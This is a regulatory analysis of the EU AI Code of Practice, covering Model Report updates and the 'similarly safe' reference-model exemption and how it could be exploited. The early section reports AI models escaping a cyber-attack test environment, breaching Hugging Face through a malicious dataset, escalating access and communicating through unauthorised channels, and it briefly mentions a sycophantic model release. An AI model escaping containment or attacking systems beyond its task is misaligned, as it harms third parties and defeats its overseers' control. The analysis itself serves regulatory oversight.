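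OpenAI would probably still have needed to update its Model Report to describe the new tests, even after withdrawing the faulty version. The original justification for the restored version might still have held, but OpenAI had learned that its tests could miss a large change in how the model treats people. Evidence that an assessment was materially inaccurate is one of the grounds for an update. If users could have come to serious harm, the episode would also count as a near miss.

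### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped a test environment while OpenAI was testing how well they could carry out cyber-attacks. They got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) describes tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's data processing. The agents then gained higher access rights and moved through the company's internal systems.

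OpenAI's descriptions of the models changed as it investigated. Its first statement attributed the breach to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". All of them had reduced safeguards so they would refuse fewer requests for cyber-attacks during the test. Five weeks later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the breach mainly to an internal-only research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, this model was a prototype that the company did not intend to release, although "pre-release" had suggested a future product.

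Lawyers and commentators have mostly discussed whether OpenAI had to report the breach as a serious incident, which is a separate duty with its own deadlines. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, takes the opposite view. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that nobody knows how it applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems.

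The duty to update a Model Report depends much less on this dispute, because the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with a "pre-release" model, which implied that it had already released GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model was on the EU market, OpenAI had to keep its Model Report up to date. The version in the test had weaker safeguards than the one on sale, but both count as the same model in risk assessment. The breach was therefore an incident involving GPT-5.6 Sol and is a ground for updating its report, even if a prototype outside the scope of the Act mainly caused it.

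Whether the breach undermined the report depends on the arguments OpenAI made in it. If OpenAI justified the risk of cyber offence by the released version's refusals, the breach proves little, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened those refusals. If it argued that GPT-5.6 Sol would stay within the limits of a task, or that its test environments could contain the model, that argument needs at least a thorough revision. The breach probably does more damage to the case on loss of control, because the models communicated through unauthorised channels and attacked systems outside their assignment. An update was very likely necessary, but OpenAI had a reasonable time to complete it because it had not deliberately changed the model. Its investigation took until 26 August, and it could hardly have written a sound update much earlier.

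If the prototype alone had taken part, OpenAI would have had to update the report on GPT-5.6 Sol only if the two were similar models or if the breach undermined the report in some other way. The Code defines a similar model as a general-purpose model that the company assumes to have materially similar capabilities, tendencies and access to tools and resources. Being "comparable in scale" is not enough, and OpenAI had described the prototype as more capable. The Code also adopts the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes unreleased prototypes, so on a literal reading the prototype could not be a similar model.

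That objection shouldn't decide the matter. Incidents with similar models are only one example of grounds for an update, and the general test isn't limited to them. If the prototype shares its training methods with GPT-5.6 Sol, its behaviour is evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol, whatever the Act calls the prototype. A company that ignored this evidence because of a definition would struggle to justify its decision if the AI Office asked about it.

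The rule on updates also covers events that may be too minor for an incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a later security incident, known as RubyGems, and that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that no deadline obviously applies when a model behaves in unintended ways but does no concrete harm. Near misses do count when deciding whether a Model Report needs updating, and unintended behaviour can undermine a safety argument without hurting anyone. The AI Office might therefore learn about such an event from an update even if the company did not have to file an incident report, although it might have to wait much longer.

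OpenAI's findings may also require other Signatories to update their reports. Measure 7.6 refers to "a similar model" without requiring it to be from the same company, and the definition lets companies rely on public information. Once OpenAI had published its findings, other Signatories with models of comparable ability had reason to check whether their own reports assumed that a test environment would contain the model. Each would then have a reasonable time to update its report, starting from the day it recognised the problem.

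## When a model counts as similarly safe, and which duties then fall away

A Signatory can skip external testing and some of its reporting for a model that poses no materially greater risk than an earlier one. The Code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". The new model still needs a Model Report, in which the Signatory must justify the comparison.

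The rule is most useful for smaller, cheaper or slightly modified models. A flagship model that outperforms all the company's earlier models will usually not qualify as similarly safe, at least for the risks that grow with its new abilities.

Each comparison concerns one risk and one version of each model. A model can therefore be similarly safe for harmful manipulation but not for cyber offence. Nothing prevents a Signatory from using a different reference model for each risk.

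### Which models can serve as a reference

Appendix 2.1 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues sets three conditions for a reference model. They cover its history, what the Signatory knows about it, and any other signs of danger.

A model meets the history requirement if it was on the market before 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code. A later model meets it if its developer completed the full risk assessment and found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The AI Office doesn't have to read or approve the report.

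Without the exception for older models, no developer would have had a reference model when the Code began. But the exception lets a model serve as a reference even though nobody has assessed it under the Code, and the developers of such models have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Developers of models released between 10 July and 2 August 2025 have the same deadline, but their models came too late for the exception. Those models can serve as references only after their developers complete the assessment and send a report.

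If a company released a model in May 2025 and trained it further in 2026, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model. But the comparison applies to individual versions, so the company would have a weak case that the 2025 release date lets it use the 2026 version as a reference.

Companies that release models in quick succession have to watch when the AI Office receives the report on a newer reference model. Suppose a company releases Model A on 7 September 2026 with an interim Model Report and plans to send the full report on 28 September. It wants to release Model B on 21 September with Model A as the reference model. The interim report probably isn't enough, because Appendix 2.1 refers to the Model Report itself and the interim version contains no test results. The company would have to send the full report on Model A earlier, choose an older reference model or do without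 the exemptions.

The Signatory must also know enough about the reference model, including its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that a Signatory has this knowledge of its own models, and of another company's model only if it has all the information needed to carry out the full risk assessment itself, including the model's parameters. A competitor's model that is available only through a paid service will therefore rarely qualify. Downloadable parameters help, but they reveal little about the training data. If the developer of a downloadable model hasn't signed the Code and so has sent no Model Report, the model can serve as a reference only if it was on the market before 10 July 2025.

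Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. If researchers showed that a model from 2024 gives useful instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, it could no longer serve as a reference model, even though it is old enough.

A model can remain a valid reference even if its own Model Report needs an update, because the report's argument may have failed while the risk is still acceptable. For example, a company that learns one of its main biology tests was flawed must update the report, but the model can still serve as a reference if better tests also show little risk. Until those tests are finished, the company would be wise not to base new comparisons on that model.

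### How the comparison works

Once a Signatory has a reference model, it applies three tests from Appendix 2.2 for the risk in question. The new model must pass all three.

1. **Risk scenarios.** After identifying the new model's risks, the Signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. **Benchmark scores.** On relevant light-weight benchmarks, none of the new model's scores is higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error.
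3. **Other differences.** The Signatory knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The scenario test can rule out a comparison before anyone looks at scores. Suppose the reference model only answers questions, while the new one can operate a computer. An attacker could get advice from the reference model but could use the new one to carry out an intrusion from start to finish, so the scenarios for cyber offence are materially different even if both models answer questions about software flaws equally well.

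The benchmark test uses quick, standard tests, which the Code calls "light-weight" benchmarks without defining the term or naming any. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from an organisation that tests AI models, suggests some benchmarks for risk assessment in general, including WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and RE-Bench, in which AI agents and human experts work on AI research problems. WMDP is clearly light-weight, but RE-Bench is much harder to describe that way. METR also warns that benchmark scores don't clearly show how much real-world harm a model could cause.

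Companies could agree on suitable benchmarks in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the Taskforce is meant to help Signatories apply the Code coherently.

The Code requires Signatories to run even light-weight benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which applies the testing standards of Appendix 3. Testers must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the relevant attackers could. The automated checks that companies run during development do not have to meet the Appendix 3 standards.

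The benchmarks must also be at least state of the art. A company that uses a model from 2024 as its reference may therefore have to run that model on new tests, which is possible only if it has kept a working copy.

The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every benchmark, so a lower average isn't enough. If it scores much lower on four cyber benchmarks and much higher on a fifth, it doesn't count as similarly safe. But the Code allows a company to disregard a minor increase in capability that causes no material increase in risk. A model that solves 63 of 100 tasks where its reference solved 62 should still qualify. One that solves 75 probably doesn't, unless the company can show that the additional tasks would be of little use to an attacker.

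The wording makes sense only for benchmarks of dangerous abilities, where a lower score is better. On a benchmark that measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, a less safe model would get a lower score and seem to pass. The test for other differences covers refusals better because it includes changes in safety mitigations. It also covers changes in design, abilities, tendencies and access to tools. A new model with the same scores as its reference could fail this test if the company had weakened its filters or given it access to customers' email accounts.

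### The safety margin

The Code requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty about the benchmark scores, the other differences between the models, and how well the Signatory knows the reference model. It gives measurement errors and missing information about the reference model as examples, but doesn't specify how wide the margin should be.

This requirement makes the comparison harder to pass, and the allowance for a negligible margin of error makes it easier. Both can apply to the same result. Suppose a new model scores one point below its reference, but repeated runs of the benchmark differ by five points. The new model's score is lower, as the rule requires, but too uncertain to show that the model is no more capable. The company should run the benchmark more times, use a larger one or give up the comparison. It shouldn't treat the five points as a margin by which the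 new model may be more capable.

### If the reference model loses its status

A reference model can lose its status when other models already depend on it, for example if researchers find a dangerous ability or an incident shows that its safeguards don't work. Within six months of the loss, the Signatory must either find another suitable reference model or meet all the duties from which the dependent model was exempt.

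Six months is long compared with the four weeks that most tests need. One reason is that any number of models can depend on the same reference, so a developer may have to find external evaluators for several models at once. But a model may then stay on the market for half a year after the argument for exempting it has failed. A developer that replaces its models every few months could withdraw the dependent model before the deadline without ever having it tested externally.

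Other duties limit this risk because they apply sooner. The Code's definition of a "similar model" explicitly includes safe reference models, so a serious incident involving the reference model is also grounds for updating the dependent model's report within a reasonable time. Providers must also still act when a model's own risks are no longer acceptable.

The Code doesn't explain how the six months fit with such an update. An update requires a new risk assessment, which normally includes external evaluation. The special rule would serve little purpose if the exemption ended immediately, so the company can probably complete the update with its own tests and add the external ones by the end of the six months. But it could hardly use the extra time to ignore evidence it already has.

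### The duties that fall away

A successful comparison has the following effects:

| Duty | What the Signatory normally does | When the duty falls away |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Has independent external evaluators test the model as part of the full risk assessment | For each risk on which the model passes the comparison |
| Access after release (Measure 3.5) | Gives independent external evaluators free access to the model | For each risk on which the model passes the comparison |
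| Six-month update (Measure 7.6) | Updates the reports on its most capable models at least every six months | If the model passes for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Publishes a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | Probably only if the model passes for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | Publishes a summary where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks | If all of the Signatory's models are similarly safe or safer |

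The exemption from external evaluation saves the most time before a release, mainly because the company doesn't have to find evaluators. For the model due on 7 September 2026, the company would no longer have to open a public call on 13 July. Its own testers still need adequate time, so the four weeks of testing from 10 August may still be needed.

Counting on this exemption is risky because a company may not know whether its model passes the comparison until late in development. Suppose the model fails on 24 August and the company hasn't yet looked for evaluators. A public call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing would move the release to 19 October. The company couldn't go ahead without evaluators, because it hadn't searched early. Starting the search while the result is still uncertain is safer.

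After release, evaluators would normally get free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning if available, and a matching version with the fewest safeguards. This lets outsiders look for dangers that the company missed. A model is exempt from this requirement only if the model itself passes the comparison for the risk in question. The Future of Life Institute's overview describes the exemption as applying when "equivalently safe models are made available", which is misleading because a company doesn't qualify by offering evaluators some other safe model.

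The exemption may also weaken the legal position of outside researchers. Signatories promise in Measure 3.5 not to retaliate against external evaluators who test a model responsibly and publish their findings. This appears alongside the duty to give evaluators access, so it is unclear whether the promise protects someone who tests an exempt model through an ordinary account.

The six-month update is only due for a company's most capable models, so a weaker model may not need an exemption from it. The exemption helps most when a company replaces its best model with one of similar ability and equal or better safeguards.

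The exemption for the public summary of a Model Report is less clear, because Measure 10.2 doesn't mention individual risks. Requiring the model to pass on every risk fits the Code's purpose better, though a company could argue that passing on one is enough. If one were enough, the public would learn nothing about the risks on which the model failed. A company might still be able to leave an exempt risk out of the summary if the information isn't necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

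Few developers of leading models can use this route to avoid publishing a summary of their Framework, because each of their models would have to count as similarly safe to a reference model, even the models that serve as references for the others.

### The duties that remain

A similarly safe model is still a model with systemic risk, and most of the Code continues to apply to it. Among other things, the Signatory must:

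- notify the Commission and keep its Framework up to date;
- complete the full risk assessment, including its own tests of the model and the safeguards;
- send the AI Office a Model Report by the usual deadline and update it when necessary;
- monitor the model after release and report serious incidents;
- keep detailed records for at least ten years after release.

Measure 7.3(1)(h) requires the Model Report to justify how both the reference model and the new model meet their conditions. For a comparison on cyber offence, a sound justification would identify the exact version of each model and give its benchmark scores. It would also list the known differences between them and explain why none materially increases the risk.

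Even if a new model passes the comparison, the company still has to apply its own criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the reference model came close to the company's limit, the new model may too. The threat may also have grown since the reference model appeared, for example because criminals have learned to combine such models with better hacking tools.

It is less clear how thorough the company's own tests must be. METR's template lets a developer run "lighter-touch evaluations" to confirm that a similarly safe model stays within established limits, and simplify its reporting. The Code has no such general exemption. Appendix 3 exempts these models only from external evaluation, and its standards for internal tests still apply. METR cautions that the template may not fully follow the Code.

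Two parts of the Code support METR's position. It says that scrutiny and the detail of reports should be proportionate to the risk. Its rule on models that lose reference status also mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full risk assessment, which suggests that some parts can be shorter. This supports running fewer or smaller tests where results for the reference model already answer a question, but not replacing the assessment with a few benchmark scores, because Appendix 2 uses those scores to decide whether the exemptions apply. A company that runs only the light-weight benchmarks would have to explain separately how it met the standards for internal testing.

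### Other ways to shorten the work

Signatories can also save work in ways that don't depend on the comparison rule, and they may use several of these for the same model.

The permission to reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate applies most clearly to later versions from the same pre-training run. If a company has changed only a released model's filters, it may be able to keep the old capability scores and retest the filters. The permission applies less clearly to a model from a new run, because Measure 1.2 refers to "the model's previous systemic risk assessments". The company can still reuse information that isn't tied to any one model, such as a review of research on how criminals obtain dangerous chemicals.

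A single Model Report for several models could suit a large model and a smaller one that learned from it. This avoids repeating explanations, but each model still needs its own risk assessment before release, and the report must be ready by the earliest release it covers.

The report may also refer to information that the AI Office already has from another report or notification. If an earlier report explained the company's method for testing filters, the next can refer to that explanation and give only the new results. This shortens the report without removing anything from the assessment.

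Small and medium-sized companies, and the somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies, may give less detail, but only as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. They may also ask the AI Office for support with external evaluation and with monitoring after release. Neither option exempts them from assessing the risks.

Commitment 6 separately exempts a model from all the Code's security measures if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model when a stronger one is freely available.

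Unlike the comparison rule, this security exemption depends only on capabilities, so the downloadable model doesn't have to be safe. The company's model must also be weaker than the downloadable one, whereas equal scores are enough under Appendix 2.2. A company could therefore be exempt from protecting a model's parameters but still need external evaluators to test it. The reverse can happen if a model is no more dangerous than the company's previous one but more capable than anything available for download.

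### GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

No public record shows that either OpenAI or Anthropic has invoked the comparison rule. If either has, its reasoning might never become public, because the justification goes to the AI Office. The hypothetical comparisons below use invented scores and assumed safeguards.

Suppose OpenAI wants to compare GPT-6.1 Sol with the stronger GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber functions, so assume that most users get a version that refuses many requests for help with cyberattacks, while a few vetted users have fuller access. Assume also that OpenAI has completed the full risk assessment for Astra and that the AI Office has Astra's Model Report.

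For cyber offence, the result depends on which versions OpenAI compares. On a benchmark of 100 hacking tasks, the models might solve the following numbers:

| Model | Without safeguards | As most users get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 60 | 45 |

Without safeguards, Sol is clearly less capable than Astra. But an ordinary user could complete more than twice as many hacking tasks with Sol as with Astra, because Sol refuses fewer requests. Sol could therefore pose the greater risk, and the difference in safeguards would be a reason not to count it as similarly safe.

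OpenAI couldn't avoid this problem by comparing the public version of Sol with the unrestricted version of Astra. Sol would score 45 to Astra's 90, but only vetted users have access to that version of Astra. Releasing Sol to everyone is a known difference that could materially increase the risk.

OpenAI could argue that the extra tasks Sol solves are too simple to matter. Cyber offence, in the Code's sense, involves large-scale, sophisticated attacks, and Astra's filters may block many harmless exercises along with the dangerous ones. The scores alone wouldn't support this argument, but it could succeed if OpenAI examined the tasks and found that none would help much with such an attack. Giving Sol restrictions as strict as Astra's and rerunning the benchmark would be simpler.

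Suppose Sol fails on cyber offence but passes on the other identified risks. OpenAI would need external evaluators only for cyber offence, both before and after release. It would probably still have to publish a summary of the Model Report if publishing it was necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The six-month update would be due only if Sol was among OpenAI's most capable models, which is doubtful while Astra is on the market.

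### Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. For this example, we assume that Fable is available to everyone and has strong filters that block help with cyber-attacks and biological weapons, while Mythos has fewer filters and is available only to vetted customers.

Anthropic wouldn't need two Model Reports, because one report covers all versions of a model. It could still compare the two versions, because each version counts as a separate model under the comparison rule.

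If Anthropic released both versions on the same day, neither could easily serve as the reference for the other, because Anthropic would need the exemption while it was still testing, before the AI Office would normally have received a Model Report on either version.

Suppose Fable comes first and Anthropic wants to use it as the reference for Mythos. With safeguards switched off, both versions should get the same benchmark scores, so Mythos passes that test. But it would probably not count as similarly safe for cyber offence and biological weapons, because Anthropic knows it has removed filters. Vetting customers is also a safeguard and might make up for the missing filters, but no light-weight benchmark measures how well it works. Anthropic would have to consider, for example, how easily a criminal could take over a vetted customer's account.

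The difference between the versions may matter less for loss of control, because filters that block questions about pathogens do little to stop a model from ignoring instructions or resisting a shutdown. If Anthropic monitors both versions equally well and gives them the same tools, Mythos might pass the test for this risk.

If Mythos comes first, Fable has a better chance of passing because it has the same abilities and stronger filters. But Fable also reaches far more people, and the Code lists how a company distributes a model and how many people use it among the possible sources of systemic risk. Fable would pass for cyber offence only if its filters reduced the risk by at least about as much as the larger number of users increased it.

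External evaluators would already have tested the underlying abilities in Mythos, so repeating that work for Fable would add little. But they might never have tested Fable's filters, and the case for releasing Fable to everyone depends on those filters. Anthropic's own staff would still have to try to break them, but under the exemption no independent evaluator would have to. It would make more sense to reuse the Mythos capability results and ask external evaluators to test only the new filters. The Code allows Anthropic to do this but doesn't require it once Fable has passed the comparison.

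## Whether the comparison rule can be exploited

Most of the obvious ways to abuse the comparison rule would breach another part of the Code. The most serious gap is that a company may be able to compare each model only with the one before it, so that small increases in risk add up without any external evaluator testing for them. The Code is unclear about whether this is allowed. Short benchmarks make the problem worse because they can easily miss a real increase in ability.

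### Old models that nobody assessed under the Code

A model from before 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full risk assessment. A company could therefore pick one with a limited safety record, show that its new model is no worse, and skip external testing for a risk that no outsider has examined.

Some of these old models could be dangerous. METR notes that Anthropic took a precautionary approach with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic decided that the model might have reached the company's threshold for dangerous help with biological weapons, and added safeguards. Claude Opus 4 is old enough to be a reference model for that risk.

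The Code guards against exploitation by requiring a new model to match its reference model in safeguards as well as abilities. A model with as much biology knowledge as Claude Opus 4 but weaker filters would fail the comparison. An old model also can't be a reference if there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

The exception matters less for new flagship models, which usually outperform anything from mid-2025, but it can keep applying to smaller models as they catch up with old flagships. It has no end date, and Appendix 2.1 requires only that the older model used for comparison has "been placed on the market", so a retired model could remain a reference indefinitely without ever going through the full assessment. Ending the exception in August 2027, when old models still on sale must comply with the Act, would close this gap with little downside.

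### The company as its own judge

ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in consultations on the Code, objects in *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that companies can bypass external evaluation by declaring a model similarly safe. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) welcomed external evaluation because it addresses worries about companies "grading their own homework". A successful comparison removes that check, and usually the public summary too, so the AI Office is likely to be the only outside body that sees the company's reasoning.

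However, the AI Office can reject a comparison that the company sincerely believed in, because the standard in Appendix 2.2 is what the company could reasonably foresee. The company has to defend the comparison in its Model Report, and the AI Office can ask for more samples of the model's answers.

In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, argues that the Code's structure limits gaming because each detailed measure serves a higher-level commitment, such as keeping risks acceptable. A company that passes the comparison on a technicality and releases a dangerous model would still breach that commitment. This is a good legal answer, but it helps only once someone discovers the danger, and external evaluators are among the people most likely to do so.

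ALLAI also argues that models with similar architectures can pose different risks depending on who uses them, how and where. That is true, but a similar architecture isn't enough to satisfy the comparison rule, and a much larger or different group of users would be a reason to think the risk has grown.

### Differences that the company doesn't know about

A new model fails the comparison if there are "known differences" that could materially increase the risk. This seems to reward ignorance, because a company that never tests whether its model has become better at manipulating people over long conversations can say that it knows of no difference.

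Other duties make deliberate ignorance difficult. The company must still run its own full set of tests, including open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviour. It must describe in the Model Report how the model's training, abilities and tendencies differ from those of its other models on the market. It must also widen its safety margin when it lacks information, which should make the comparison harder to pass.

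The remaining case is a change that surprises everyone. With the flattering version of GPT-4o, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had measured no difference in sycophancy, although its testers' unease might have counted as other grounds for concern. Outsiders are especially useful in such cases because they may try things that the developer didn't think of. Given the Code's purpose, "known" should at least cover whatever the required tests would have revealed.

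### Choosing convenient benchmarks

The Code doesn't specify which benchmarks to use, so a company could choose ones on which its new model can't score much higher than the reference model. If the reference model already answers 98% of the questions correctly, even a far more capable model can gain only two percentage points.

Such a test would hardly meet the requirement that benchmarks be relevant and at least state of the art. The company also can't report only the benchmarks that suit it, because the Model Report must contain all relevant results. Realistic tests, in which a model works on a long task, may be too slow to count as "light-weight" benchmarks, but the company can't ignore their results. If it runs them for its own risk assessment and the new model does better, it knows of a difference in ability.

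Manipulation of the reference model's score is harder to spot. A company could give the old model better tools and more attempts than the new one, which would raise the score that the new model has to stay below. The old model's score can also be raised by accident if the model saw the test questions during training. Either way, the higher score makes the new model look safer. The Code requires rigorous testing and mentions keeping test data out of training as one way to show it. For a model from before July 2025, though, the AI Office may have no Model Report to check the score against.

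### Choosing convenient versions

Because each comparison concerns one version of each model, a company could try to exploit the rule by comparing a heavily filtered new version with an unrestricted old one. This fails because the new version would reach many more people, as the earlier example of GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows.

As a further safeguard, the glossary in the chapter by Samwald and colleagues applies the single-version meaning to the exemptions from external testing as well as to the comparison. If a heavily filtered version passes the comparison, only that version is exempt. A less filtered version on sale would need its own comparison or external evaluators.

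A company might still compare two filtered versions and overlook how easily attackers can bypass the new model's filters. But testers must match the skill of the relevant attackers, so they should try to bypass the filters too. The Model Report must also compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, which would show how much safety depends on the filters.

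### Six months with a failed reference

A company whose reference model has lost its status could wait until the last week of the six-month period and then name another doubtful reference model. If that model also lost its status, the company could claim another six months.

The replacement must meet all the conditions for a reference model when the company names it, so the company can't choose a model it already has reason to doubt. The loophole delays outside testing more than it delays action on a known danger, because the duties to act on unacceptable risks and to update the Model Report apply sooner.

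### Chains of comparison

Suppose external evaluators test Model A. The company then shows that Model B is similarly safe and releases it without external testing. If Model B can be the reference for Model C, and Model C for Model D, a long line of models could rely on one external evaluation of Model A.

The case against chains starts with Appendix 2.1, which requires a reference model to have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" unless it predates the Code. Under the last paragraph of Appendix 2.2, a company whose model loses its exemptions must complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process. If those parts still have to be completed, Model B hasn't completed the full process and can't be a reference. METR's template has no legal authority, but it supports this reading. It has the developer "complete the full risk assessment processes"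 for models whose reference has failed.

A company could answer that Measure 1.2 requires the full process before every release, with no exception for similarly safe models. If Model B hadn't completed that process, its release would have broken the Code. Model B could complete it without external evaluation because Appendix 3.5 requires such evaluation "unless" the model is similarly safe. The Code also lets a company proceed without external evaluators if it searched early and found none, and nothing suggests that a model released this way can never be a reference. Finally, the Code contains no rule that an exempt model can't serve as a reference, which the drafters could easily have added.

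Both readings are defensible, but the case against chains is stronger. An exemption allows the company to release Model B without external testing, but it doesn't mean that the testing took place. The Code uses the phrase "full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process" in both appendices and treats the exempted work as part of that process. The instruction to interpret the Code in light of its purpose also supports this reading, because chains weaken the link between a model and the evidence for its safety.

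If Model B used the exemption only for harmful manipulation, the strict reading, taken literally, might disqualify it as a reference model for every risk, because it did not complete the full process. But Appendix 2.1 defines a reference model "with regard to a systemic risk", so it makes more sense to let Model B serve as a reference for cyber offence if external evaluators tested it for that risk.

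Forbidding chains would barely burden an honest company, which could still compare Model C with Model A. If Model C is close to Model B but no longer close to Model A, the company loses the exemption, but a new external test is most useful in that case.

Chains would also complicate the six-month rule. If they were allowed and Model A lost its status as a reference, Model B would have six months to find a new reference or complete the missing tests. If Model C's six months began only after Model B failed to do either, Model C might not be tested externally for a year, and later models for even longer. A better reading is that the six months begin at the same time for every model whose case depends on the same evidence. If the problem with Model A also casts doubt on Model B, Model B immediately stops being a sound reference.

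### How small increases add up

Suppose a company uses a benchmark with 500 questions, and Model A answers 40% correctly. If another model's score is also near 40%, the difference between the two has a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, assuming that their answers vary independently. A company that treats any smaller difference as negligible would accept a successor that scores 42%. It could then compare the next model with that successor, and so on:

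| Model | Score | Rise since previous model | Rise since Model A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40% | – | – |
| B | 42% | 2 points | 2 points |
| C | 44% | 2 points | 4 points |
| D | 46% | 2 points | 6 points |
| E | 48% | 2 points | 8 points |
| F | 50% | 2 points | 10 points |
| G | 52% | 2 points | 12 points |

Each model passes when compared with its predecessor, yet Model G scores 12 points above Model A. Comparing each model with Model A instead would show a clear difference by Model E. A company that releases a model every three weeks would reach Model G 18 weeks after Model A.

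The company could get the same result without relying on measurement error, because the Code lets it disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It might sincerely argue, for each of six two-point increases, that the increase makes no material difference.

Two parts of the Code limit this drift even if chains are allowed. The safety margin should stop the company from treating all 6 points of uncertainty as room for improvement. The company must also compare every model with the risk tiers in its Framework, which don't change when the reference model does. If a tier begins at 50%, Model F reaches it no matter how similar it is to Model E. But the company sets its own tiers and runs its own tests, and no external evaluator would have checked the scores or the safeguards since Model A.

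### Why finding no difference isn't enough

A short test often fails to detect a real difference between two models, so a company that reports "no statistically significant difference" has not shown that they are equally capable. With 500 questions, a model that is truly 2 points better than its reference will score no higher about a quarter of the time by chance.

Chance can also make a safe model fail. Two equally capable models will rarely get the same score, and the new one will score higher about half the time. If the company used five independent benchmarks and allowed no increase, an equally capable model would pass all five less than 5% of the time. The Code therefore needs some margin of error, but a company shouldn't get a wider margin by using a shorter test.

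The sound method is to decide first how large an increase would matter, and then to collect enough evidence to rule it out. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If *d* is the increase to rule out, written as a fraction, and both models score about 40%, the number of questions for each model is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ *d*²

The figure 1.645 limits to 5% the chance of passing a model that is really *d* better. The figure 0.842 gives an equally capable model an 80% chance of passing. The results are demanding:

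| Increase to rule out | Questions per model |
| --- | --- |
| 1 point | about 29,700 |
| 2 points | about 7,400 |
| 5 points | about 1,200 |
| 7.7 points | about 500 |

A benchmark of 100 tasks could reliably rule out only increases of about 17 points or more. Halving that threshold requires four times as many tasks.

These figures assume that the two models' results are unrelated. If both models answer the same questions, the company can compare them question by question, which removes much of the noise. Suppose the models are equally capable and their results differ on only 10% of the questions. Ruling out a 1-point rise would then take about 6,200 questions, and a test with 500 could rule out a rise of about 3.5 points. Similar models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so this method suits the comparison rule well.

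The Code doesn't require a company to rule out a 1-point rise. If a company can show, for example, that an extra 5 points on a biology test would give an attacker no material help, it needs only enough questions to rule out a rise of more than 5 points. But it should choose the figure before seeing the scores and explain it in the Model Report. The Code lists large enough samples and measures of statistical power among the ways to show that a test is sound. If a company can't say how large an increase its test would have detected, finding no increase is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

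### The precedent of medical devices

Regulators have used a similar rule for decades. In the United States, most medical devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), usually without clinical trials, that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called a predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an earlier device, so chains of comparisons are normal.

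The chains can become long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh had one direct predicate but 33 in its full ancestry, over about seven generations. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers didn't have to prove that such devices were safe and effective. The Code has a similar exception for models from before July 2025.

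Manufacturers later recalled three of the ancestral meshes because flaws in their design or materials had seriously harmed patients. Of the 74 new meshes with known predicates, 12 descended from at least one of the three. Zargar and Carr showed that the approval route made it possible for the new meshes to inherit the flaws, but not that they had.

The drift in the example of Models A to G is known in medical device regulation as "predicate creep". Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, describe how small accepted changes add up until a device bears little resemblance to the last one with real evidence behind it. They traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, through 50 devices in 15 product categories, including an operating-table accessory and a surgical sponge.

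They also discuss "split predicates", where a manufacturer compares different features of one device with different predecessors. A metal hip implant combined three features that had each seemed safe in other devices. It went on sale without clinical testing, and its manufacturer had to recall it because it shed particles. An AI company could try something similar, since it may use a different reference model for each risk. A new model might match one reference in hacking ability and another in its ability to work unsupervised, yet be the first to combine the two. The Code handles this better than 510(k) because the combination may create a new risk scenario, and the company must also judge whether the overall risk is acceptable.

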